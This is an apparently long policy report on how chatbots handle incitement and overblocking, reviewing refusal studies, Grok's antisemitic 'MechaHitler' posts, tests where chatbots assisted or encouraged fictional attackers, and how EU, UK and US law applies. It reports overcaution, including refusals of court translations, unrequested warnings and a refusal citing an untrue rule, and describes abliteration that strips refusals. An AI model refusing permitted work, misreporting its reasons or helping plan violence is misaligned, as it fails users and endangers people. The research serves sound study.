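Wuhrmann and colleagues took 100 severe passages from the court's public rulings and made 5,200 prompts from them in German, French, Italian and English. They ran each prompt three times on five open-weight models similar to those the court uses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7 percent of summary requests and 7.0 percent of translation requests. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused about 7 percent of each. The other three almost never refused, but one of them, Google's Gemma 4, attached a warning to 26.5 percent of its translations.

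A court needs a faithful translation, so adding a warning can cause harm. The researchers note that staff could see a comment about how horrific a crime was as an attempt to influence their judgement. Gemma would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only refusals.

Refusal rates also differed by language. Llama refused 13.6 percent of translations into French and 1.9 percent of translations of the same passages into German. The researchers attribute this difference to uneven safety training across languages.

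They also tested whether telling Llama about its user would reduce refusals. On a sample that included many prompts it had previously refused or hedged, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved the refusal rate. A longer prompt that expressly permitted sensitive content reduced refusals only moderately. The one-sentence prompt might also work for someone with no connection to a court.

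Removing the model's capacity to refuse was more effective. The researchers used abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern associated with refusals, and Llama's refusals on the court's material fell to zero. Llama also became much more vulnerable to harmful requests. That tradeoff may be acceptable on a court's private computers, but abliteration would be a bad way to reduce overblocking in a public chatbot.

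These rates are for the court's most disturbing material. Most of the more than 15,000 rulings the researchers started with contained nothing sensitive. None of the passages was chosen for incitement, but a model that won't summarise a judge's account of an assault may also refuse to summarise a trial for incitement.

### How far to trust the rates

The choice of prompts probably affects the results more than anything else. The Future of Free Speech team chose its prompts by consensus, and the organisation has some interest in finding restrictions because it campaigns for free expression. But it published the prompts, so critics can judge them. Greene and Shapiro reduced the risk of biased selection by sampling headlines, though only from English-language sources focused on the United States.

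None of these tests measures how often an ordinary user gets a refusal, because the researchers looked for difficult subjects. Repeating Wikipedia text is closer to everyday use, but it is very different from writing a protest leaflet.

The judges can also be wrong. GPT-4o, which Greene and Shapiro used to identify each answer's position, was 89 percent accurate against human coders. Its 11 percent error rate is large compared with some of the reversal rates they measured. But it found few reversals by Gemini, so judging errors probably don't explain all the reversals by GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

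SpeechMap replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast in early 2026, mainly to save money. About 5 percent of its past judgements changed, and the overall share of complete answers stayed almost the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 35 to 29 percent on the same answers. The new judge belongs to xAI, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Claude's drop isn't clear evidence of favouritism, because Google's Gemma 3 27B lost even more and some small Microsoft models gained. Still, a second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

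Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted a post that contradicted the request as a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used a classifier that checked only whether the text could be a social media post, whatever position it took. This was a sensible way to remove refusal messages from an experiment, but it would have counted all 58 or so reversals among GPT-4o's "no" posts as successes.

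Chance adds further uncertainty. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27 percent of the variation in refusals to randomness in the models' answers, and the 2025 test submitted each prompt only once. With 40 posts per model, a refusal rate of 32 percent has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the difference between Grok and Qwen is too large for that.

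The lawfulness of the refused speech is mostly an assumption. The assumption is safe for the Swiss rulings, which the court had published, and for nearly all the Wikipedia pages. The Future of Free Speech researchers designed their prompts to exclude illegal content, but they admitted there is no clear line between what they call "soft" hate speech and the kind that aims to dehumanise or harm. SpeechMap selects speech for being contentious, which does not establish whether it is lawful.

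A court would judge the model's answer, not the prompt. A model could answer a request for a post about "white-on-black crime" with a dry discussion of statistics or a call for revenge. If the model refuses, there is no text to assess, so a researcher can establish at most that a lawful answer was possible.

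## How much incitement do models produce?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often chatbots produce incitement in ordinary use. The evidence consists of one notorious public failure, several tests with deliberately dangerous prompts, and a few violent crimes by people who had talked to a chatbot beforehand.

This evidence covers three kinds of output: hateful or violent text, encouragement of a user who already talks about violence, and practical help with an attack. A single failure rate for all three would be misleading.

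### Grok's posts on X

The best-known example of hateful text from a model is a series of posts that xAI's chatbot Grok published on X in July 2025. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", Grok named Adolf Hitler and added that he would "handle it decisively, every damn time", according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

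Early reports blamed a change to Grok's public system prompt over the July 4 weekend. The new instructions told it to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed this instruction on July 8, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

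xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. Late on July 7, a software update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions and concluded that three lines were responsible. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo hatred already present in a thread when it should have refused.

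That explanation fits replies to hateful users better than it fits the antisemitic posts that, according to Engadget, Grok sometimes wrote unprompted. Outsiders can't repeat xAI's experiments, but if the company is right, instructions that mention neither Jews nor violence can be enough to cause a failure like this. A business might have innocent reasons for telling its chatbot to match the customer's tone.

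Grok's answer about Hitler wouldn't meet the *Brandenburg* test, because it contained no call to break the law, let alone immediately. It comes closer to meeting the Rabat test, because the post was public and antisemitic, and praising Hitler's decisiveness is close to endorsing genocide. But nobody at xAI appears to have intended incitement, and recklessness wouldn't be enough. There is also no evidence that the post made an attack likely. A prosecution under the Rabat test would probably fail, but X still had good reason to remove the post.

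### Hateful text on request

A model can also write antisemitic material because a user asks for it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. Its prompts were meant to resemble those of average users. The ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) gives the example of a YouTube script that called "Jewish-controlled central banks" the "puppet masters" behind every major economic collapse.

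The script blames Jews for disasters without telling viewers to do anything, so *Brandenburg* would protect it. Under the Rabat test it could count as advocacy of hatred, but whether it incited anyone would depend on who uploaded it, who watched it and what was happening at the time.

ADL scored the models out of 100 on how well they detected and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Claude came first with 80 and Grok last with 21, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

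A low score doesn't show that a model produces incitement. The models did worst at summarising documents, partly because some models set out the arguments for a hateful theory without calling it harmful or offering counterarguments. A historian studying extremist pamphlets may want that kind of summary. The index also covers theories about Zionists and Zionism, where people often disagree about whether a statement is hatred or political criticism.

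### Encouraging a user who is drawn to violence

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) came closer to testing for incitement by studying how chatbots respond to people who hold extremist views or want to act on them. The researchers work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. Two analysts held separate conversations with each of ten chatbots, posing as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some of these users were only curious, some were already convinced, and some wanted to take action. The analysts rated the risk of 1,800 answers from 1 to 5.

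No chatbot suggested or encouraged violence, and nearly all argued against it. Even Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, insisted on legal methods, although 162 of its 180 answers scored 4 or higher. Of the 1,620 answers from the nine mainstream chatbots, 54 scored that high, or one in 30.

Most of these high-risk answers were probably lawful. Of the 216, including Arya's, 121 introduced or endorsed a conspiracy theory and 68 encouraged political action, such as protesting or supporting a fringe candidate. Courts in most democracies would protect a person who gave the same political advice.

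A smaller number of answers came closer to incitement. Twenty-nine encouraged the user to prepare for warfare or organise vigilantes, and 26 of those came from Arya. Twelve were vague about violence or treated it as a likely outcome. Nine of these came from mainstream chatbots, all in conversations with a user who wanted to act.

The finding that no chatbot encouraged violence therefore depends on a fine distinction. A chatbot that advises a man to form a vigilante group against the migrants in the hostel hasn't told him to attack them, but it has moved him closer to doing so. *Brandenburg* would probably protect the advice because no crime is imminent. Under the Rabat test, the private setting would weigh against a finding of incitement, since the chatbot has an audience of one. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, regards that privacy as part of the danger. "Social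 media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026).

The table compares the six developers' chatbots that appear in both studies.

| Chatbot | ADL score out of 100 (higher is better) | Average risk in Dukić and colleagues, from 1 to 5 (lower is better) | High-risk answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
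| Claude | 80 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 49 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama | 31 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Grok | 21 | 1.3 | 2 |

Grok has the worst ADL score but the second-lowest average risk in the later study. xAI may have improved Grok between the two tests, or Grok may be better at calming an angry user than at spotting antisemitism in a document. Either way, a chatbot's ranking on one of these tests poorly predicts how it will do on the other.

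AI companions, which companies design for friendship or romance, gave 33 of the 54 high-risk answers from mainstream chatbots, and one companion, Nomi, gave 22 of those. The analysts had set the companions to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", which may have raised the companions' scores, though users can choose similar settings.

Conversations also became riskier as they went on. Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 for the first answer to 2.1 for the tenth. Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim at first but adopted it by the end. Ten prompts is a short conversation compared with the months some users spend talking to a chatbot. Windeler and Rice point out in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that few studies examine long conversations about violent extremism. They are helping to develop a benchmark for such conversations.

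The Center for Countering Digital Hate found more direct encouragement in *Killer Apps*, a study it conducted with CNN and published in March 2026. Between November 5 and December 11, 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of religious buildings. They added clues to the user's motives, such as racist remarks and the slang of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

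Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The study covered 720 answers, or about 72 per chatbot, so Character.AI encouraged violence in roughly one in ten of its answers. DeepSeek told one would-be attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. That phrase is harder to interpret, because people say much the same to a friend going hunting. DeepSeek may have failed to connect the question about guns with what the user had written earlier.

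Telling a boy to shoot a politician is unprotected under *Brandenburg* if the speaker means it and the boy is about to act. In these tests the boy was fictional, and a court would still have to find somebody with the necessary intent. The Rabat test would apply only if the target was a national, racial or religious group, so a call to bomb a synagogue could qualify, but a call to shoot up a school normally wouldn't.

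### Practical help with an attack

Encouragement was a small part of what the Center found. Eight of the ten chatbots gave practical help in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of an attack, doing so in 76 percent of its answers.

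According to slides from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, the chatbots' help included where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons would do the most harm, and the layouts of schools and political offices. Much of this information is easy to find and harmless in most conversations, such as when a parent asks for a map of a school. The request becomes alarming because of what the user has already said, so the study mainly tested whether chatbots connect a request with earlier messages.

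Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Meta said it had made a fix, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Those replies are plausible, since companies replace their models every few months, but a retest with the same prompts would be the best evidence. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* describes the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour, because the researchers tried each combination only twice. Small differences between chatbots are therefore unreliable, but the small number of trials hardly explains why one chatbot helped every time and another mostly refused.

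Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies, tested 27 models with single questions about terrorism. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that about a third of the answers gave usable help to a would-be attacker. The lower figure doesn't mean that these models were safer than the Center's ten chatbots, because the questions were different and no conversation revealed the user's plans.

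The largest of these tests, a benchmark called EVIL, covers crime in general, with 5,747 requests across 269 types of offence. Wang, Xie and colleagues built it from Chinese and American court judgments for *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025). They had a language model turn the facts of a case into a first-person story, then added a question that revealed an unlawful purpose. One story came from a Chinese case about smuggling rice.

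GPT-4o avoided helping in only 57 percent of cases in both countries. On the American cases, the rate ranged from 25 percent for Mistral's Magistral to 85 percent for a small version of Llama 3.1. Llama gave the user a warning or guidance in only 1 percent of its answers to those cases, which makes its high score less impressive. All of these models are now out of date.

The overall figures probably overstate how readily these models assisted with violence. The models were more cautious about severe crimes, especially openly violent ones, than about common offences such as illegal gambling and disorderly conduct. Disorderly conduct can overlap with protest, as it did in *Hess*. Some of the requests asked for excuses to use after a crime, which is unrelated to incitement.

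Wang and colleagues also found that, on the American cases, models were more likely to help users who said they belonged to a racial minority. A user's race has no bearing on the speaker factor in the Rabat test. A developer that gives a model more information about its users would need to check that the model doesn't respond to irrelevant details.

A map or a list of gun shops would not count as incitement under *Brandenburg* or the Rabat test. Failure rates based on such outputs are therefore a reason to improve safeguards against attack planning, but weak evidence that a model will write the call to attack the hostel.

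### Conversations that came before violence

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise." Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

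A court examined the facts of this case, unlike those of many later ones. They show that the chatbot approved of Chail's plan, but not that it gave him the idea. He had joined Replika only that December, after applying earlier in the year for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. Dukić and colleagues conclude that the chatbot validated his beliefs without explicitly advocating terrorism.

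The reply wouldn't meet the *Brandenburg* test, since nobody behind it intended an attack and Chail didn't act for weeks. It also falls outside the Rabat test, because the target was one woman rather than a group. A refusal rule based strictly on either test would have allowed it.

The later cases rely more on allegations. In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. If true, this is serious, but agreeing with a delusion is different from urging a killing. Such agreement is closer to dangerous speech than to incitement, because people who believe someone is planning to attack them can see violence as self-defence.

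Dukić and colleagues also say that a chatbot guided a user to consider a mass-casualty event. The news story they cite is about a lawsuit over Google's Gemini, so this too is an allegation. The widow's suit over the Florida State University shooting alleges both encouragement and help with planning, and a court would need to examine the two claims separately.

Months before the February 2026 mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over signs of violent activity but didn't alert the police. Windeler and Rice write that the shooter "allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack". The ban shows that the user's activity worried OpenAI, but not what ChatGPT wrote back, so it is no evidence that the chatbot encouraged the attack.

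Attackers have also reportedly used chatbots to explore plans or targets. Dukić and colleagues cite as examples the stabbings at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Both cases concern practical help, and nothing in their account suggests that a chatbot urged either attacker on.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some future attackers will be among them by chance. To show that a chatbot caused an attack, an investigator would need evidence that the attacker would otherwise have waited, chosen a less deadly plan or done nothing. Chat messages can provide some of this evidence, for instance if a user says he has given up on an attack and the chatbot talks him back into it. No court appears to have found yet that a chatbot caused an attack.

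Some experts doubt that AI will transform terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the complaint that speculative worst cases have shaped many of the claims. It predicts that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. That seems to fit the evidence on organised groups, but it is less reassuring about a lonely individual like Chail, who needed no organisation and whose plan met with approval from a chatbot on his phone.

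### Why there is no rate

The tests measure how chatbots respond to dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary use. To estimate how many calls to violence a model writes on request, a researcher would also need to know how often people ask:

calls written per million conversations = requests per million × share of requests the model fulfils.

If a model fulfils 5 percent of requests for a call to violence, and 20 in a million conversations contain such a request, it will write one call to violence per million conversations. If 2,000 in a million do, it will write 100, even though its failure rate on a test is the same. This calculation leaves out encouragement that nobody requested, like some of Grok's posts.

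A developer could estimate the rate from its own records, but if incitement is rare, it would need a very large sample. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no calls to violence, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate was below one per million, they would have to read about 3 million conversations without finding any.

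A content classifier can pick out the most suspicious conversations for people to read. The reviewers' count is a minimum because it leaves out the coded calls that the classifier missed. Those are scattered among the unflagged conversations, where the reviewers would face the same sampling problem.

Even a complete count would include fiction and unpublished drafts, so it wouldn't measure incitement in the legal sense. Grok's replies on X would be easier to assess because they are public immediately, so outside researchers could sample them without seeing private conversations.

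## Should the line differ from country to country?

The same text can be lawful in one country and a crime in another. A flyer attacking the king of Thailand is ordinary political speech in Australia, but in Thailand its author could face up to 15 years in prison for lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting the monarchy. A developer with users in both countries has to decide which law its model should follow. In a 2026 test, several models refused to write such a flyer even though the request came from Australia.

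### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board ran that test in March 2026 and published it in July. Its researchers sent requests about the authorities in ten jurisdictions to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

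In each jurisdiction the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. They then used seven templates:

- two requests for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick;
- three yes-or-no questions, on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it;
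- two requests involving violence, one for a reasoned argument that violence against the target is justified and one for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

Five repetitions of every combination would have given 14,000 answers, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524. CoPE, the small policy-reading classifier, identified refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral counted as a refusal.

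| Type of request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were 8.63 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The percentages alone would give a ratio of about 3.2. The published ratio is higher because the analysis allows for large differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. With only ten jurisdictions, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it is substantial even at the low end of the interval.

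Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Its refusal of a flyer about Turkey's president cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", which was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited lèse-majesté laws. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

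Local law can't be the whole explanation either, because Taiwan, which protects political speech well, had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The models may have learned from their training data that anything about Taiwan is sensitive. *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, points to training data that governments have influenced. Safety training and deliberate restrictions are also possible causes, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

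The averages are safer to rely on than the figures for individual models, some of which conflict. For example, according to the study's text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material, but the study's Taiwan table lists a 25 percent refusal rate for that model.

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57 percent of those answers about restrictive governments and 12 percent of those about permissive ones. A warning about arrest is good advice for someone in Bangkok but mostly irrelevant to demonstrators in Brisbane, whom the Board gives as an example of people these models might fail.

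The study has other limits. The researchers sent every prompt in English from Australia, so the results don't show what a Thai speaker in Thailand would get. They switched off the cloud providers' safety filters and tested the underlying models, not the chatbot apps. Seven templates are a small sample of political speech, and newer versions of the models now exist. Still, the pattern appeared in so many models that one company's mistake is unlikely to explain it.

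### Were the violent requests lawful?

Most models refused nearly all requests involving violence. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification for violence in 46 percent of cases, and Grok 4 Fast wrote violent satire in 35 percent, the highest rates for those two templates.

Most of these prompts had a lawful answer, and the Board's researchers did not intend them to produce incitement. *Brandenburg* protects an abstract argument that violence is justified. The Rabat test wouldn't treat such an argument as a crime either, because hostility to a government is not national, racial or religious hatred. Gemini's answers drew on the right to revolution, just war theory and tyrannicide, which philosophers have debated for centuries. Even cartoonish violence against the prime minister counted as fulfilling the request for a limerick.

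Most of these refusals were therefore overblocking by the legal standard, and Gemini's 46 percent does not measure underblocking. A company still has a reasonable case for refusing some of the requests. An essay arguing that people would be right to attack a named, living president could help cause an attack, and in Europe, someone who published it intending to cause one might commit the offence of public provocation to terrorism. An essay on whether violence against the House of Lords could ever be justified is much less dangerous.

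The study doesn't report separate refusal rates for named leaders and institutions. But six of the ten models refused more than 97 percent of the violent requests, and only a quarter of the requests named a leader, so those six can hardly have been treating leaders and institutions differently.

### Which laws cover a chatbot's output?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) defines illegal content by reference to EU law and the laws of member states. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026, a first for a chatbot. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks related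 to illegal content. The DSA also lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks, so OpenAI must also consider overblocking.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that a service can be a search engine even if it composes an answer instead of listing links. But many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think ordinary chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this remains unsettled. If it doesn't count, the duties that begin in January 2027 might apply when ChatGPT looks up local news before drafting a call to attack the hostel, but not when it drafts the same call from memory.

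Before the designation, *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) proposed another route. Kaun, who works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that chatbots are hosting services because they store users' prompts. Their providers would then have to give people a way to report illegal content. The hosting classification fits prompts better than answers, since a host stores what its users supply and a chatbot composes its own replies. The DSA's strongest protections apply to platforms that disseminate information to the public, so Kaun also wants a new legal category for chatbots. Kaun thinks the EU's AI Act does little to fill the gap because it mainly regulates the underlying models.

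British law has a similar gap. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it searches several websites or databases, lets users share content with one another, or can generate pornography. If a chatbot outside the Act wrote the call to attack the hostel, the Act's duties would begin only when someone shared the text on a service such as X.

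In the United Kingdom, whether content is illegal depends on British criminal offences. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a bot's output can amount to an offence, and it makes no difference whether anything done with the content takes place in the country. A provider has to consider whether there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones. For automated content, under *Part 11 Supplementary and general* of the Act, the provider considers the mental state of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. For a ghostwritten post, that is presumably the user. If a chatbot urges violence unprompted, it might be the company, which will rarely have intended that.

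Users can build chatbots and share them with others. Ofcom has treated the output of these chatbots as user-generated content, but CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers that interpretation questionable.

In March 2026, ministers acknowledged that the Online Safety Act's application to generative AI was "uneven" (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, lets ministers extend the rules to illegal AI-generated content through a new section 216A, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported criticism of the proposed power's breadth. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) points out that the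 new Act only lays the groundwork. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies that break the extended rules could face fines of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

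In the United States, the First Amendment rules out most laws against hateful output, and some federal pressure is against restricting output. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Commission's premise speculative but considers the refusals in the Oversight Board's study a real problem. The proposed statement probably doesn't cover a refusal to write an opinion piece, since the user hasn't asked a factual question.

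China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit output that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Although the rules use the word "incite", a protest flyer could easily break them without urging violence.

### Three policies

A developer could follow the strictest law everywhere, follow the law where each user is located, or use international human rights law as a common minimum standard. The table shows what each policy would mean for four requests if the developer added no stricter rules.

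| Request | Strictest law everywhere | User's location | Human rights floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack the hostel | Refuse | Refuse almost everywhere | Refuse |
| Post mocking the migrants | Refuse | Write in the US; possibly refuse in Germany | Write, unless circumstances make it incitement |
| Flyer criticising the Thai king | Refuse | Refuse only in Thailand | Write |
| Essay denying the Holocaust | Refuse | Write in the US; refuse in Germany | Disputed |

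Following the strictest law everywhere is simpler than varying the line by country. Text posted online crosses borders immediately, and German prosecutors can sometimes pursue material from abroad. A developer also can't change an open-weight model's behaviour by country once people have downloaded it. One cautious rule would protect the company and, for hate speech, the people the text attacks.

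The strictest speech laws often protect rulers rather than vulnerable groups. Applied literally, a policy of following the strictest law everywhere would give the Thai and Chinese governments a veto over what Australians can ask a model to write. Some laws also contradict each other. In 2015 Cyprus made it a crime to deny the Armenian genocide, while Turkish prosecutors have charged people who called the killings genocide with insulting the nation. A model can satisfy both countries only by avoiding the subject. A developer could follow only the strictest democratic laws, but it would then need a principle for choosing among them.

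Adapting the line to the user's country respects each legislature's choices. Germany bans Holocaust denial because of its history, and Americans needn't live under the same ban. Social media companies already use geo-blocking, which hides a post in one country but leaves it visible elsewhere. The Board describes this as a less restrictive way to comply with bad laws. A developer could do something similar with a system prompt or classifier that depends on the user's country.

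If a model followed the law of the user's country, it would withhold help from the people who need it most. A Thai dissident would be refused help with a flyer because the law there is repressive, while a user in Brisbane could have one in seconds. The user's location is also a poor guide to the audience, since a journalist in Berlin may be writing for an American magazine, and anyone can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network. The models in the Oversight Board's study often seemed to follow the law of the country they were writing about, but there is little reason to prefer that law, which may be neither the user's nor the audience's.

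A human rights floor would give every user the same basic protection. The Covenant protects political criticism, so the model would write the flyer for users in both Bangkok and Brisbane. It would refuse to write the call to attack the hostel in either city. The UN's guiding principles on business also support this policy, under which companies facing conflicting demands should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". Social media companies have already worked through many of these conflicts, so AI developers could draw on their experience.

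International human rights law does not set a consistent minimum standard. The United States does not fully accept the article on incitement in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and lawyers still disagree about what "hostility" means. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial in 1996, but said in 2011 that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. A company also can't defeat a court order by citing a UN principle. It may have to comply, leave the country or put its local staff at risk.

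The human rights floor is still the best default, because it is the only one of the three that gives a company a reason to resist a repressive law. The company can then make exceptions by location. If a valid German law requires a refusal, the model can refuse users in Germany and still answer everyone else. The Board recommends telling users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and naming the country and the restriction. It also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests. A Thai user who learned that the lèse-majesté law had blocked a flyer would at least know that the refusal was not a judgement about whether the flyer was dangerous.

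## What would a refusal rule built on the legal factors look like?

A refusal rule can use the legal factors without requiring a model to prove all six. The rule could base a starting response on the text's wording, which a model can judge fairly well. Evidence about the other factors could then make that response more cautious.

The closest published attempt appears to be a content moderation experiment. In *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, Vargas Penagos (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 apply Facebook's hate speech policy to statements from ten European Court of Human Rights cases. GPT-3.5 removed 46 percent of the statements when the prompt contained only the policy. It removed 95 percent when the prompt also included the six Rabat factors, with a false positive rate of 91 percent.

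The Rabat experts wrote the factors to keep criminal law narrow, but GPT-3.5 seems to have used them as six more reasons to remove a text. It also had few facts to apply them to. Both models removed the least when the prompt combined several human rights standards with Facebook's exception for newsworthy content. GPT-3.5 then removed 45 percent and GPT-4 47 percent. Part of GPT-3.5's improvement may have come from losing an interview that it had wrongly removed before, which no longer fit with the longer prompt.

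In that interview, the Danish journalist Jens Jersild spoke to members of a racist group. The Court held that Denmark should not have convicted him. Vargas Penagos gave a customised version of ChatGPT the Court's guidance and Facebook's policy, then showed it three versions of the interview. The model removed the bare transcript but kept the two versions that explained who was speaking. For one of these, it cited the Court's judgment in the case, so its answer may have drawn on the outcome from its training data.

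The experiment used only ten cases and two models that are now obsolete. But it suggests that a rule should specify what makes a text acceptable as well as what makes it dangerous, and what a model should assume when it lacks the facts.

### An illustrative rule

The rule in this table is an illustration, and no developer appears to have tested it.

| Step | Evidence the model may use | Default if there is none |
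|---|---|---|
| 1. Act requested: explain, argue, satirise or call for action | The request, any surrounding story, and the model's own draft | Judge the text as an ordinary reader would |
| 2. Target and action urged | Names, groups, places and times; known coded terms | Assume the text urges only what its words urge |
| 3. Signs of purpose | Everything the user has written in the conversation | Assume the usual purpose of that kind of text |
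| 4. Route to publication | Posting tools, the number of versions requested, the system prompt | Assume the user may post one copy |
| 5. Current tension around the target | A warning from the developer, a news search, the user's own account | Assume an ordinary day |
| 6. Likelihood and severity of harm | The results of the other steps | Assume serious harm is unlikely unless the text urges violence |

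The first step has to separate endorsing violence from calling for it, which existing checklists don't always do. *xList-Hate* (2026), a method for detecting hate speech through a series of questions, covers both by asking whether the speaker "encourages or legitimizes" violence by others. A philosopher's defence of killing tyrants and a call to burn down a mosque could both get a "yes" to that question.

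The second step has to separate kinds of action. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark for Singapore, puts "Kick all Chinese out" and "Burn their temple" at the same level of severity, as explicit calls for harm. Both are hateful, but only the second urges violence. The text must also urge the action. One definition published by Agarwal and colleagues covers a text "demanding or predicting" harm to a group, so it could include a police officer's warning of an attack.

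The first two steps determine the starting response:

| What the text would do | Starting response |
|---|---|
| Explain, argue or satirise, or urge lawful action | Comply |
| Urge lawbreaking without violence or discrimination, such as blocking a road | Comply with context |
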